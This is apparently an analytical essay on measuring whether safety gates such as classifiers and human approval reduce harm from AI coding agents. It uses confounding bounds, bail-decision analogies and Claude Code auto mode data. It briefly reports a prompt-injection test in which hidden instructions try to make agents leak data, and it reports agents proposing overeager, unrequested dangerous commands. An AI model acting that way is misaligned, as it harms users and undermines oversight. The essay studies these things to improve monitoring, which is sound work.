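If Γ is 1, there is no hidden cause. In the example, the odds of confirmation computed from the log are 0.5/0.5 = 1. The true odds are 0.8/0.2 = 4 for live systems and 0.2/0.8 = 1/4 for test systems, so Γ is 4.

Let *b* be the propensity computed from the log. Bruns-Smith's formulas imply that the true harm rate lies between

(logged harm rate) × [*b* + (1 − *b*)/Γ] and (logged harm rate) × [*b* + (1 − *b*) × Γ].

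With *b* = 0.5 and Γ = 4, the two factors are 0.625 and 2.5, so the harm rate is between 2.5% and 10% both for always asking and for never asking. Because the ranges are the same, the log can't show which is safer. The true rates, 2.5% and 10%, are at opposite ends of the range, so this hidden cause distorts the estimates as much as any hidden cause of its strength could.

The range is narrower for an action that appears often in the log. If operators had asked for confirmation in 90% of cases, the factors would be 0.925 and 1.3, and a logged rate of 4% would give a range of 3.7% to 5.2%. A hidden cause can therefore distort the estimate less when the policy being evaluated is close to current practice.

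#### Choosing the limit

The log can't reveal Γ. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) says that policymakers choose Γ based on how strong they believe the confounding is. If another method gives credible bounds, they can use those bounds to calibrate Γ. In a study of job training, the paper bases its benchmark on the random assignment of eligibility.

A company can also calculate how large Γ must be to overturn its conclusion. Namkoong and colleagues call this value the design sensitivity. Suppose operators confirmed half of all requests, and the log showed 2% harm with confirmation and 6% without. The upper limit for always asking is 2% × (0.5 + 0.5 × Γ), and the lower limit for never asking is 6% × (0.5 + 0.5/Γ). Both limits equal 4% when Γ is 3, so the conclusion that asking is safer holds for any hidden cause that changes the odds by a factor of less than 3.

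We can often say more by considering which way the hidden cause biases the log. It could overturn the result that caution is useful only if operators skipped confirmation mainly on the dangerous requests, which would be odd. If operators are instead more careful when they sense danger, the log makes caution look less useful than it is. If caution still looks useful in such a log, the evidence for it is stronger than the range suggests.

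*PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends trusting the estimate when the range is narrow and collecting more data when it is wide. This is sound advice, but the range is only as credible as the chosen Γ.

#### Sharper bounds

Multiplying by the two factors gives the tightest possible range for rare harms, but a very loose one for common outcomes. Suppose 90% of confirmed requests end in a completed task. With *b* = 0.5 and Γ = 4, the range is 56% to 225%. The lower end is too low and the upper end is impossible because the calculation changes the weight of every success at once, even though the weights have to average 1.

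If we apply the factors to the 10% of failures instead, the failure rate is between 6.25% and 25%, so the success rate is between 75% and 93.75%. Statisticians call such a range sharp, meaning that it can't be narrowed without changing the assumptions.

Hess, Frauen and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding*, derive a formula for the sharp range when there is one decision with any number of possible actions. An earlier method by Kallus and Zhou searches for the worst case among weighted outcomes. Hess and colleagues argue that this search is unstable because the weights can be large, and that its bounds aren't sharp. Their estimator has the lowest possible variance for this problem in large samples. That helps a company with a limited log, but better estimation can't remove the uncertainty from the hidden cause. It couldn't narrow the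 example's harm range of 2.5% to 10%, because that range is already sharp.

### When a hidden cause affects many steps

A weak hidden cause can greatly distort estimates from logged data if it affects every step of a session. Namkoong and colleagues show this with a simple model, restated here in terms of harm. Half of all sessions are doomed and end in harm whatever anyone does. The rest are safe. At each step, the operator chooses the cautious action about 55% of the time in safe sessions (odds of 1.2 to 1) and about 45% of the time in doomed ones (odds of 1 to 1.2).

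A safe session is 1.2 times as likely as a doomed one to have a cautious first step, and about 38 times (1.2²⁰) as likely to have 20 cautious steps in a row. So only about 1 in 39 sessions with 20 cautious steps is doomed. Importance sampling therefore estimates a harm rate of 2.5% for a policy that is always cautious and 97.5% for one that never is, although the true rate is 50% for both. More data doesn't correct this error, and over 50 steps the factor of 38 grows to about 9,100.

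#### Confounding at one step

Namkoong and colleagues conclude that off-policy evaluation is almost always unreliable when a hidden cause can affect every decision. They therefore study problems in which the hidden cause affects only one decision. In their main example, doctors decide whether to give antibiotics when a patient with suspected sepsis arrives. Other illnesses missing from the records may influence that first decision, but the researchers assume that doctors then follow standard protocols based on recorded measurements.

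They used simulated patients, so they knew the true effects. Their factor compares any two values of the hidden cause, so it is larger than the Γ above. In the confirmation example it would be 4 divided by 1/4, or 16. They generated the data with a factor of 5 and compared a policy that gives antibiotics at the start with one that doesn't. Their method showed that antibiotics were better for any assumed factor up to 5.6. A simpler method, which multiplies or divides every outcome by the factor, could show this only up to 1.75, so it would have been inconclusive at the true factor of 5.

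An AI agent fits this pattern if a person approves the task at the start and the agent then works alone from fully logged context, but not if the person approves commands throughout the session. Namkoong and colleagues also found that estimation became difficult beyond about 10 steps, because too few sessions resembled those the target policy would produce.

#### Causes that last and causes that don't

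Kallus and Zhou obtain useful bounds for processes that run indefinitely, even with confounding at every step. They use visit-frequency weights. Their key assumption is that the ratio of visits under the two policies is the same for every value of the hidden cause. This holds, for example, if the hidden cause takes a new random value at each step. They warn that without such an assumption, the bounds may have to be "exponentially conservative".

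They say that a hidden trait fixed from the start can also satisfy the assumption, whereas Bruns-Smith treats a fixed trait as the simplest hard case. Bruns-Smith's view is safer to follow in the confirmation example. Asking reduces damage on live systems and changes nothing on test systems, so its effect on how often damaged systems appear differs between the two groups.

Bruns-Smith compared the two kinds of hidden cause on four small test problems in which higher scores are better. Confounding affected only the first step. One set of lower bounds came from the method of Namkoong and colleagues, which allows the hidden cause to persist, and the other came from Bruns-Smith's own method, which assumes a new hidden value at every step.

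| Test problem | Logging policy | Target policy, ignoring hidden causes | Lower bound, cause may persist | Lower bound, new cause each step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy problem | 0.34 | 0.52 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| Graph | −0.18 | 0.70 | 0.03 | 0.40 |
| Discrete MC | −18.2 | −15.7 | −64.5 | −16.0 |
| Gridworld | −0.50 | −0.36 | −2.39 | −0.41 |

If the lower bound on the target policy's score is above the logging policy's score, the target policy is better, given the assumed strength of confounding. The bounds prove this for three of the four problems if the hidden cause is assumed to be new at each step, but only for the graph problem if it can persist.

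Part of the difference arises because the two methods define strength differently. When Bruns-Smith repeated the comparison with the same number for both methods, the bounds for a persistent cause improved on the first two problems but remained unusable on the other two.

This is a problem when evaluating AI agents, because the most plausible hidden causes, such as whether a system is live or whether an engineer has a backup, last for the whole session. If the company assumed a new cause at each step, it would calculate a narrow range for a different problem from the one it has.

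When hidden causes are new at each step, expert knowledge can narrow the range further. Bruns-Smith adds a second limit, on how much the hidden cause can change what happens next. Without this limit, the bound in the gridworld problem fell below the logging policy's score before Γ reached 3. With the limit set to 2, the bound stayed above that score for every Γ tested, up to 10. No such limit is available in the confirmation example, because harm is impossible on test systems and fairly common on live ones.

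### Judges, bail and missing outcomes

Researchers who study bail have long faced a similar problem. If a judge releases a defendant before trial, the records later show whether he returned to court, but if the judge detains him, nobody learns what he would have done. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017) describes data like this, in which past decisions determine which outcomes are recorded.

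An approval log likewise lacks the outcomes of refused commands. Human judgement makes this gap worse, because the people a judge releases may differ from those she detains in unrecorded ways, such as how they behaved in the courtroom.

#### Starting from the most lenient judge

Lakkaraju and colleagues propose a method called contraction, which needs several judges who hear similar cases. It starts with the people a lenient judge released, whose outcomes are known. The algorithm ranks them by predicted risk and detains the riskiest until the overall release rate matches that of a stricter judge. The analyst then compares how many of the remaining people failed to return to court with how many of those released by the stricter judge did.

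Suppose two judges each hear 1,000 cases. The lenient judge releases 900 people, of whom 90 fail to return. The stricter judge releases 800, of whom 76 fail to return. The algorithm detains the 100 people it considers riskiest among the lenient judge's 900. If those 100 include 30 of the 90 who failed to return, 60 failures remain among the other 800. The algorithm then releases as many people as the stricter judge, with 16 fewer failures.

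The method doesn't require guesses about the 100 people the lenient judge detained, because they stay detained. For the same reason, it can't show what would happen if the algorithm released any of them. It evaluates the lenient judge and the algorithm together, and the algorithm can only make the judge's decisions stricter.

The comparison is fair only if courts assign cases almost at random. If the lenient judge received mostly minor cases, the 900 defendants she released would be less risky to begin with, which would make the algorithm look better than it is. Random assignment spreads hidden differences between defendants evenly across the judges, apart from chance.

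*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (Chen, Li and Mao, 2025) reports that Lakkaraju and colleagues and Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) both used this approach on bail data and found that algorithms could do better than some judges at reducing repeat offending. This is evidence against assuming that people's extra information always improves their decisions, though outperforming some judges is a modest standard.

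A company could use contraction if it assigned approval requests to engineers by rota. It would take the commands its most lenient engineer approved and check how much harm a stricter gate would have stopped. But detention works like a stop-only gate, because someone in custody can't skip a hearing. Contraction therefore leaves *q* unknown for a deny-and-continue gate.

#### What random assignment can establish

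Chen and colleagues call contraction a heuristic and replace it with a formal analysis. They treat the judge's identity as an instrumental variable, something that changes the decision but is otherwise unrelated to the outcome. Their method requires that judges differ in their decisions, that assignment is unrelated to the defendants' hidden traits, and that the judge affects the recorded outcome only through the release decision.

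These conditions alone give a range for the failure rate if everyone were released. In the example, 90 of the lenient judge's 1,000 defendants failed after release, and between 0 and 100 of the people she detained would have failed, so the rate would be between 9% and 19%. The stricter judge's records give a wider range, 7.6% to 27.6%, so they don't narrow the estimate.

An exact answer needs another assumption. With two judges, Chen and colleagues' formula becomes the difference in failures divided by the difference in releases:

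(90 − 76) / (900 − 800) = 14%.

This is the failure rate implied by the 100 extra releases, and the formula applies it to all 1,000 defendants. That is valid only if the hidden traits that make the two judges disagree about a defendant are unrelated to that defendant's risk. But judges probably agree about the safest and most dangerous defendants and disagree mainly about those in between. Chen and colleagues consider the assumptions needed for an exact answer too strong in practice, so they derive the ranges.

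Judges can also differ in skill. *Symmetry, presumptions, and the judges design* gives an example in which judges decide whether people have been negligent. One judge finds 95% of negligent people and 5% of diligent people liable, while another finds 55% and 45% liable. Because 60% of the people are negligent, the first judge finds more people liable overall (59% compared with 51%), but is much less likely to find a diligent person liable.

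Suppose, as in the example, that a wrong finding of liability raises a diligent person's chance of later negligence from 10% to 20%. Of 400 diligent people, about 42 would later be negligent if they saw the first judge and 58 if they saw the third. The first judge finds more people liable, so comparing the judges would suggest that liability makes diligent people more careful, when it does the opposite.

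Engineers who approve commands surely differ in skill too. An expert may refuse more commands than a beginner but fewer harmless ones. A company that compared only their overall refusal rates could draw the wrong conclusion about refusals.

#### Randomising the advice

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) shows how to test whether advice helps despite the missing outcomes. It uses the Dane County trial described earlier, which randomized whether the judge saw a risk assessment. Judges could release someone without a deposit or require cash bail.

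A judge makes an error by releasing someone who then fails to return or commits a crime, or by requiring cash bail from someone who would have caused no problem. The records can't show the second kind of error. But write *G* for the unknown share of people who would cause no problem if released without a deposit. Then

share wrongly required to pay = *G* − (share released who caused no problem).

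Random assignment makes *G* the same with and without the assessment, apart from chance, so it cancels when we subtract one error rate from the other:

difference in error rates = [released with a problem − released without a problem]_with − [released with a problem − released without a problem]_without.

Every term on the right is in the records. The calculation requires that the assessment affects defendants only through the judge's decision, so the judge mustn't tell them about it.

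The assessment did not significantly improve the judge's decisions. The judge's decisions differed from its recommendation in about 30% of cases when the judge had not seen it and about 25% when the judge had, but the error rate hardly changed. Following the assessment automatically would have done worse than the judge, mainly because it would have required cash bail from more people who would have caused no problem. A large language model also did worse than the judge.

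These results show that a reasonable-looking risk score can fail to improve decisions. They don't contradict the contraction studies, which compared other algorithms with other judges. In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) says the main difficulty is having to evaluate a new system with data collected under the old one. Randomising whether judges see the advice avoids much of this difficulty and leaves the decision with them. A company could similarly show its engineers a monitor's score for a random half of approval requests.

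### Limits on how different the refused cases are

A company with no random assignment can instead make an assumption about the missing outcomes. Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022), in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, assume a limit on how much risk differs between selected and unselected cases that look alike in the records. They argue that such a limit can be easier to judge than Γ, because few people can say how strongly a hidden cause influenced a judge's or doctor's past decisions.

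Suppose engineers approved 900 of 1,000 similar commands and 1% of those caused harm. If the refused commands are up to *δ* percentage points more dangerous, the harm rate from running all 1,000 is at most

0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × (1% + *δ*) = 1% + 0.1 × *δ*.

If *δ* is 10 points, the rate could be as high as 2%. A company that could accept 1.5% would need to be confident that the refused commands were at most 5 points more dangerous than the approved ones. Reviewing a sample of the refused commands could show whether that is plausible. This calculation covers only the commands, not what the agent does later in the session.

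Rambachan and colleagues applied their method to personal loan applications at a large Australian bank. An analysis that ignored hidden causes suggested that a credit score was more accurate for applicants with higher incomes. The researchers then calculated how strong the hidden causes would have to be for this difference to disappear, and left readers to judge whether that was realistic. They also showed how to derive the limits from other data, such as whether a rejected applicant defaulted on a loan elsewhere, which a bank may know.

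More recent papers differ mainly in how much they assume about the missing outcomes. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) assumes that past decisions depended only on recorded features, so similar cases with known outcomes can be used to estimate the missing ones. This approach could suit decisions by an automatic reviewer that sees only logged text and decides partly at random, but not decisions by an engineer who knows about a backup that the log doesn't record.

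Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026) show in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* that some conclusions need no assumption about how people made the past decisions. For certain measures of accuracy and fairness, they can test whether any possible set of missing outcomes would make an existing algorithm the best available compromise. If none would, they construct a replacement that is more accurate for each of two groups and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes are. They also point out that the EU's AI Act requires appropriate accuracy from high-risk systems, and that a figure based only on observed outcomes may misrepresent a system's accuracy.

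Averages can hide the rare disasters that a gate is meant to prevent. *Hidden Tails* (2026) therefore studies the average loss in the worst few per cent of cases, and calculates how high or low it could be given the missing outcomes. It also ranks those outcomes by how much learning each one would narrow this range, relative to the cost of learning it. A company could use such a ranking to choose which refused commands to run in an isolated copy of its systems. For example, a database deletion that might have destroyed everything or nothing would be worth testing long before a hundred file edits that could have done little damage.

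## Comparing sessions with and without the gate

Once a company makes its gate optional, its log will include refusals and what the agent did after them. The company can then count harm in gated sessions instead of predicting it. But if users choose whether to switch the gate on, the gated sessions may differ from the others in ways the gate didn't cause.

Anthropic published a comparison of this kind in August 2026, when it announced that auto mode would become the default in Claude Code. Auto mode uses a classifier as its gate, while manual mode asks the user before most edits, commands and network requests. Anthropic took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged for review and had a model grade each one for harm. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the manual mode sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions.

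Both groups used agents with some kind of check, so the figures compare two forms of caution. Manual approval was also looser than it sounds, because in June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Some of these rules allowed any shell command, and many more allowed any Python or similar program, which is nearly as permissive. The 6.3% therefore describes manual approval as people use it, which is a sensible baseline for choosing a default. But a company whose agent runs without any checks would need figures for unchecked sessions, which Anthropic didn't include.

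### Who uses which mode

Users have good reasons to choose manual mode for dangerous work. Anthropic's documentation page *Choose a permission mode* recommends manual mode for sensitive work and unfamiliar code, and auto mode for long tasks. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an engineer at Gusto who leaves auto mode when he works on production infrastructure and checks each call by hand. An engineer at the self-driving company Nuro uses auto mode for all his coding, but turns it off when the agent reviews colleagues' code on his behalf.

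This could produce the whole gap. Suppose serious harm occurs in 1% of sessions that touch production systems and 0.05% of other sessions, whichever mode the user chooses. If 40% of manual sessions and 10% of auto mode sessions touch production, the harm rates are

0.4 × 1% + 0.6 × 0.05% = 0.43% and 0.1 × 1% + 0.9 × 0.05% = 0.145%.

Manual mode looks three times as dangerous, although the mode makes no difference. The real comparison could have the same problem because Anthropic set its threshold for serious harm at production-level damage.

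Adjusting for the type of task would remove only part of the difference between users. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers about how much autonomy they gave their agents in 11 activities, such as testing and planning. Differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in autonomy, compared with 2.1% for differences between activities. Two developers doing the same kind of work may therefore choose different modes.

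Some of these personal differences would make auto mode look worse than it is. In the same survey, developers who gave agents more autonomy also tended to approve actions without close review. If they adopt auto mode first, manual mode keeps the more careful reviewers, and the comparison understates how much the classifier helps those who switched. Experience could instead make auto mode look better than it is. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and that this share rises to over 40% after roughly 750 sessions. If experienced users also adopt auto mode sooner and write clearer instructions, their sessions would be safer even without the classifier's help.

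#### Plans, models and dates

Some users could not use auto mode for part of the period. It became available to Max plan subscribers in April, on the Opus 4.7 model, according to release notes from Anthropic (2026). It became available on the cheaper Pro plan, and on the smaller Sonnet 4.6 model, only in the week covered by Anthropic's *Week 21 · May 18–22, 2026* (2026). The following week, Opus 4.8 became the default model on the Max plan, according to later release notes (Anthropic, 2026).

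A weaker model probably makes more mistakes, so part of the gap may come from the model rather than the classifier. Anthropic could check this by comparing sessions on the same plan, with the same model, in the same week. Its announcement gives only the overall percentages, which aren't adjusted for any of these.

#### Consenting accounts

The sessions came only from accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data for training and analysis. According to Anthropic's *Data usage*, individual subscribers can choose whether to allow training on their data, while business and API data are excluded unless the customer opts in, so the sample probably consists mostly of individuals. People who work with confidential code have a reason to refuse, and 52% of the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey worked on such projects.

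This makes the result harder to apply to a company whose engineers have production credentials and whose administrators restrict what the agent can do. The comparison between modes isn't necessarily biased, since both groups had to consent.

#### Sessions that change mode

A session can also change mode partway through. Users can switch at any time, and Claude Code falls back to manual approval after repeated blocks. Sessions that fall back are likely to be riskier than average, because the agent keeps attempting actions that the classifier blocks.

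Suppose 10 harms occur in 10,000 sessions that started in auto mode, and 4 of them occur in the 200 sessions that fell back to manual mode. If the analyst counts those 200 sessions as manual, the harm rate for auto mode drops from 0.10% to about 0.06%, and the 4 harms are added to manual mode's total. A company should assign each session to the mode in which it started. Anthropic doesn't explain how it handled sessions that changed mode.

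The company can reduce the other differences by comparing the same engineer's sessions in both modes. This removes the effect of anything about the engineer that stays constant, such as skill or general carefulness. It doesn't help when an engineer switches mode because a task is dangerous. In that case, the company can use the ranges from "Hidden causes behind logged decisions" to calculate how strong the remaining selection would have to be to explain the result, or it can control who gets the gate (see "Small experiments that fill the gap").

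### Shares of flagged sessions

Even if users had chosen their mode at random, 6.3% and 2.4% would not be harm rates. They are shares of the sessions that the safety pipeline flagged, and the two modes may have had very different numbers of flags. Here is an invented example:

| Mode | Sessions | Flagged sessions | Flagged sessions with serious harm | Share of flagged sessions | Share of all sessions |
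|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 10,000 | 100 | 6 | 6% | 0.06% |
| Auto | 10,000 | 250 | 6 | 2.4% | 0.06% |

The two modes are equally harmful, but auto mode appears two and a half times as safe because more of its flagged sessions are harmless. These counts are hypothetical but consistent with the published figures. If the pipeline had flagged only 40 auto mode sessions, about 1 of them (2.4%) would have been harmful, and auto mode would have been about six times as safe as manual mode.

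The full relationship is

harm rate = (share of sessions flagged) × (harmful share of flagged sessions) / (share of harmful sessions flagged).

Anthropic published only the middle quantity for each mode. Assuming the pipeline catches the same share of harmful sessions in both modes, the harm rates would be equal if it flagged auto mode sessions 2.6 times as often as manual ones.

The flag rates could plausibly differ for a few reasons. According to Vorwerck, Claude Code works nine times as long between interruptions as it did under the previous default. If sessions also become longer, each one contains more actions that could raise a flag. The pipeline might also flag attempts that the classifier blocked. All of these blocked attempts would lower the harmful share, but the gate improved safety only when it blocked an attempt that would have caused harm.

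The share of harmful sessions that the pipeline flags can also depend on the mode. Suppose auto mode in the example actually has 15 harmful sessions, but the pipeline flags only 6 because nobody watches the overnight runs or complains about them. The table would look the same, but the true harm rate in auto mode would be 0.15%, two and a half times the manual rate. A company can estimate how much its pipeline misses in each mode by reviewing random samples of that mode's unflagged sessions.

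#### What the severity levels add

Anthropic reports that the gap held at every severity level it tested. This is evidence that the result doesn't depend on setting the threshold at 7 out of 10 or on a few borderline sessions.

It doesn't solve the problem with the flags, because the number of flagged sessions is the denominator at every level. Suppose each mode in the example also had 20 sessions with at least moderate harm. The shares would be 20% for manual mode and 8% for auto mode, so the same false gap would appear. Riskier tasks in manual mode could also raise the share at every level.

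Anthropic also gives no counts, so the percentages don't show how much of the gap could be due to chance. If there were 6 harms among 100 flagged sessions and 6 among 250, the gap would be weak evidence of a real difference. With ten times as many harms and sessions, chance would be a very unlikely explanation. Sessions from the same person aren't independent, and a single engineer in Vorwerck's article had started 2,425 sessions since December. Anthropic should therefore calculate its margin of error by resampling users rather than sessions.

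#### A model as the judge of harm

The grading model also had to rate how explicitly the user had asked for each action. This is difficult in manual mode, because a user who clicks "approve" has agreed to the command without asking for it. If the grader treats approval as an explicit request, it will leave out some of the harms in manual mode. If it ignores approval, it will include commands the user read, understood and wanted.

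Small errors matter because the percentages are small. Suppose the true share is 2.4% in both modes, and the grader wrongly finds serious harm in 4% of the harmless manual sessions but in none of the harmless auto mode ones. The manual figure would then be

2.4% + 97.6% × 4% = 6.3%.

That would be a surprisingly large difference for one model grading both groups, so this explanation seems less likely than the choice of tasks or the flag rates. The company could test for it by removing anything that reveals the mode, including approval prompts and denials, from a sample of sessions and having people grade them. Removing all of this may be impossible in some sessions.

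### The tester study

Anthropic's other main evidence is the study in which 1,053 paid testers refused 13.6% of planted dangerous commands and the classifier blocked 89%. This study avoids most of the problems above. The testers worked on coding tasks in a test environment. They knew someone was evaluating them, but not what the study measured, and the planted commands would never run.

Anthropic gives the totals and the number of cases in which only the classifier or only the tester blocked the command. The rest of the table follows by subtraction:

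| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Because the testers and the classifier judged the same commands, differences in tasks, users, plans or models can't explain the result. There was no flagging pipeline, and nobody had to decide afterwards whether harm had occurred. Chance is not a plausible explanation either, with 800 disagreements in one direction and 6 in the other.

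The table also shows that these testers would have added little to the classifier. They refused only 6 of the 116 dangerous commands it missed, so using both would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers also became less attentive, refusing about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate didn't change.

#### What the paired design leaves open

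People's catch rate depends heavily on the setting. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied 113 people from outside the software industry who supervised a simulated agent through a day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of those seven, more than four times the rate among Anthropic's testers.

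The tasks were easier because unwanted actions were common, the prompts described each action in plain language, and the session was short. Even so, only 12% of the participants who were asked to approve every action blocked an unrequested call to the airport, while 79% blocked a public post about the user's trip. The 13.6% therefore applies to paid testers facing a rare technical prompt, and another company's engineers could do much better.

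We can't assume that engineers would pay more attention to their own systems, where a mistake has consequences, because the evidence is mixed and self-reported. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, and found that scrutiny depended on an action's consequences as well as on trust and time pressure. But Wu and colleagues found that, for six of seven types of action, developers of safety-critical systems approved actions without close review more often than other developers did.

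The classifier's 89% also depends on which commands the researchers planted. Yang and colleagues used requests that often left the user's permission unclear, and Claude Code's gate missed about half of the unauthorised actions. It also blocked 19 of 52 authorised actions, a type of error that the tester study didn't measure.

A higher catch rate also may not reduce harm proportionally. Suppose the agent proposes dangerous commands equally often in both modes, and each one that gets through causes harm. The testers let through 86.4% and the classifier 11%, so auto mode should have about an eighth of the harm in manual mode. In production, the gap was only 2.6 times. Less obvious dangers would narrow the gap, as in Anthropic's March test, where the classifier missed 17% of real overeager actions (see "The part of a gate's effect that logs do show"). Harm that follows a block or more careful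 users in manual mode would also narrow it. The flag rates could have moved the ratio either way, so we can't tell how much each of these factors contributed.

Still, the tester study is strong evidence that the classifier recognises obviously dangerous commands far better than a distracted reviewer. The study and the production comparison together make it likely that auto mode is safer than typical manual approval for typical users. I would not use 2.6 as an estimate of how much safer, and neither result shows that the classifier does better than the Gusto engineer who checks every production call by hand.

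#### Tests with and without the gate

Another test in the same announcement compares auto mode with an unchecked agent. Trajectory Labs, an outside evaluator, ran 72 scenarios ten times each. In each scenario, instructions hidden in outside content tried to make the agent do something harmful, such as leak data. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. With checks bypassed and no extra safeguards, the average success rate was still only 0.09%. Almost all of the protection therefore came from the models themselves, and the gate could have reduced the success rate on these attacks by at most 0.09 percentage points. Without the result for the unchecked agent, a reader might have credited the gate with all of the protection.

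Anthropic also strengthened the classifier before changing the default. After the safety company Apollo Research shared successful synthetic attacks, the classifier's miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%. The production figures from May and June may therefore come from a weaker gate than users have now.

### How caution changes the way people use an agent

People may remove a gate that interrupts them too often. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from the 93% that Anthropic reported in March, but they reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval. A plan gives them more to judge than a permission prompt, which may show only a line of code. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than a lasting preference, so the company shouldn't treat it as permission to stop asking.

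A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks bypassed, and 62% of users have either bypassed checks or chosen not to see a shell prompt again. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and found automatic approval in 80 of them, or 28%. The closeness of that share to the quarter of Claude Code sessions that start without checks doesn't show that bypassing checks is harmless, because the reports may involve other products and don't count the sessions that went well.

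Letting people write their own rules may not help either. One group in Yan's study chose in advance whether the agent could spend money, send messages, delete things or read private data. In 114 of their 140 rules, they told the agent to ask each time. They received fewer prompts overall than people who had to approve every action, but this did not make them more careful. They approved 67% of the unwanted actions the agent asked about, compared with 40% among people who had to approve every action.

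The effect of a new gate therefore depends on what its users did before. Suppose 10,000 sessions move to a gate with a harm rate of 0.1%. If half previously ran without checks at a harm rate of 0.4% and half had careful manual approval at 0.04%, harm falls from 22 cases to 10. If all previously had careful manual approval, harm rises from 4 cases to 10. At Gusto, Vorwerck found an engineer who had wanted the speed of bypassing checks but settled on auto mode, the kind of switch that reduces harm.

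A less intrusive gate can also lead people to use the agent more. The Nuro engineer runs three or four sessions in parallel and once left an agent working from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. Anthropic reports that auto mode users on business plans ship about 25% more pull requests (proposed code changes). Productive engineers may adopt auto mode sooner, so we can't attribute the whole difference to the gate. If the gate caused the full increase, harm per pull request would have to fall by 20% to keep total harm constant.

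### Harm per session, per task and in total

When a gate changes how people use an agent, the choice of denominator can decide which gate looks safest. Suppose a company tries three forms of caution for a year each:

| Form of caution | Sessions | Completed tasks | Harms | Harms per 1,000 sessions | Harms per 1,000 completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person approves each action | 60,000 | 45,000 | 120 | 2.0 | 2.7 |
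| Stop-only gate | 150,000 | 75,000 | 180 | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| Deny-and-continue gate | 120,000 | 160,000 | 240 | 2.0 | 1.5 |

Manual approval has the least harm in total, because engineers find the agent tedious and use it less. The stop-only gate has the least harm per session, but this is partly because engineers have to restart blocked tasks, and each restart counts as another session. The deny-and-continue gate has the least harm per completed task, because its long sessions often include several completed tasks.

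Harm per session is the easiest measure to calculate but usually the least useful here, because a gate can lower it by splitting the same work into more sessions. If the company has a fixed amount of work to do, harm per completed task is the best of the three measures. If the rates stay the same, the company should expect about 267 harms per 100,000 completed tasks with manual approval, 240 with the stop-only gate and 150 with the deny-and-continue gate.

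A convenient gate may lead engineers to give the agent work that nobody would otherwise have done. Total harm can then rise even when harm per task falls, so both matter, and the company has to decide whether the extra work is worth the extra harm. The logged total can also be misleadingly low. Engineers who avoid a tedious agent may do the same tasks by hand or with a tool the company doesn't monitor, and any database they delete that way won't appear in the agent's log.

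## Small experiments that fill the gap

The company lacks one number, the harm rate *q* after a block. It can measure *q* directly by blocking some commands at random, and a few hundred blocked sessions may be enough.

### Blocking a random tenth

Suppose the company runs the gate on its next 100,000 sessions. About 3,000 of them should reach a command that the gate would refuse. At that point, with probability 0.1, the software enforces the refusal and keeps the gate on for the rest of the session. Otherwise the command runs, and the gate only records its verdicts.

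About 300 sessions then get a real block. If 3 of them end in harm, the estimate of *q* is 1%, with a 95% interval from about 0.2% to 2.9%. The whole interval lies below the break-even rate of 5.33%, so the company can conclude that the gate reduces harm. Even at the upper limit, the harm rate with the gate would be

0.04% + 3% × 2.9% = 0.13%,

compared with 0.2% without it.

A small trial can work here because harm is about 27 times as common in these sessions as in the whole log, and the other numbers are already in the log. Random blocks also restore support. A blocked session now has a propensity of 0.1 and a weight of 10, so importance sampling gives (40 × 1 + 3 × 10) / 100,000 = 0.07%. On the ungated log, the same method gave 0.04% because it left out harm after a block.

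The upper limit stays below the break-even rate if at most 8 of the 300 sessions end in harm. How likely that is depends on the true value of *q*:

| True harm rate after a block | Expected harms in 300 sessions | Chance that the trial shows a benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3 | Over 99% |
| 2% | 6 | 85% |
| 3% | 9 | 45% |
| 4% | 12 | 15% |

A gate with a *q* of 3% would still prevent 70 of the 200 harms, but this trial would fail to detect the benefit more than half the time. With 1,200 blocked sessions, the chance of detecting it would rise to about 98%.

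The 2,700 sessions that continue without a block also give a new break-even rate for the same weeks, model and tasks. If the company had replaced its model since it recorded the old log, the 5.33% might no longer apply.

The software should make its random draw once per session. If it drew again for every command the gate would refuse, a session with three such commands would have only a 1 in 1,000 chance of having all three refused. Most sessions with a block would then mix refusals and permissions, and so match neither the gated agent nor the ungated one.

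### Adding caution and removing it

Running the trial before the company has a gate takes no protection away from anybody. About 16 of the 300 blocked sessions would otherwise have ended in harm. The main drawback is the work lost in the other 284.

Withholding an existing gate is harder to justify, because it lets through commands that the company has reason to think are dangerous. Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West (2022), in *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines*, raise the same objection to experiments that exempt random users from moderation. Those users' posts may hurt other people, and malicious users could exploit the exemption.

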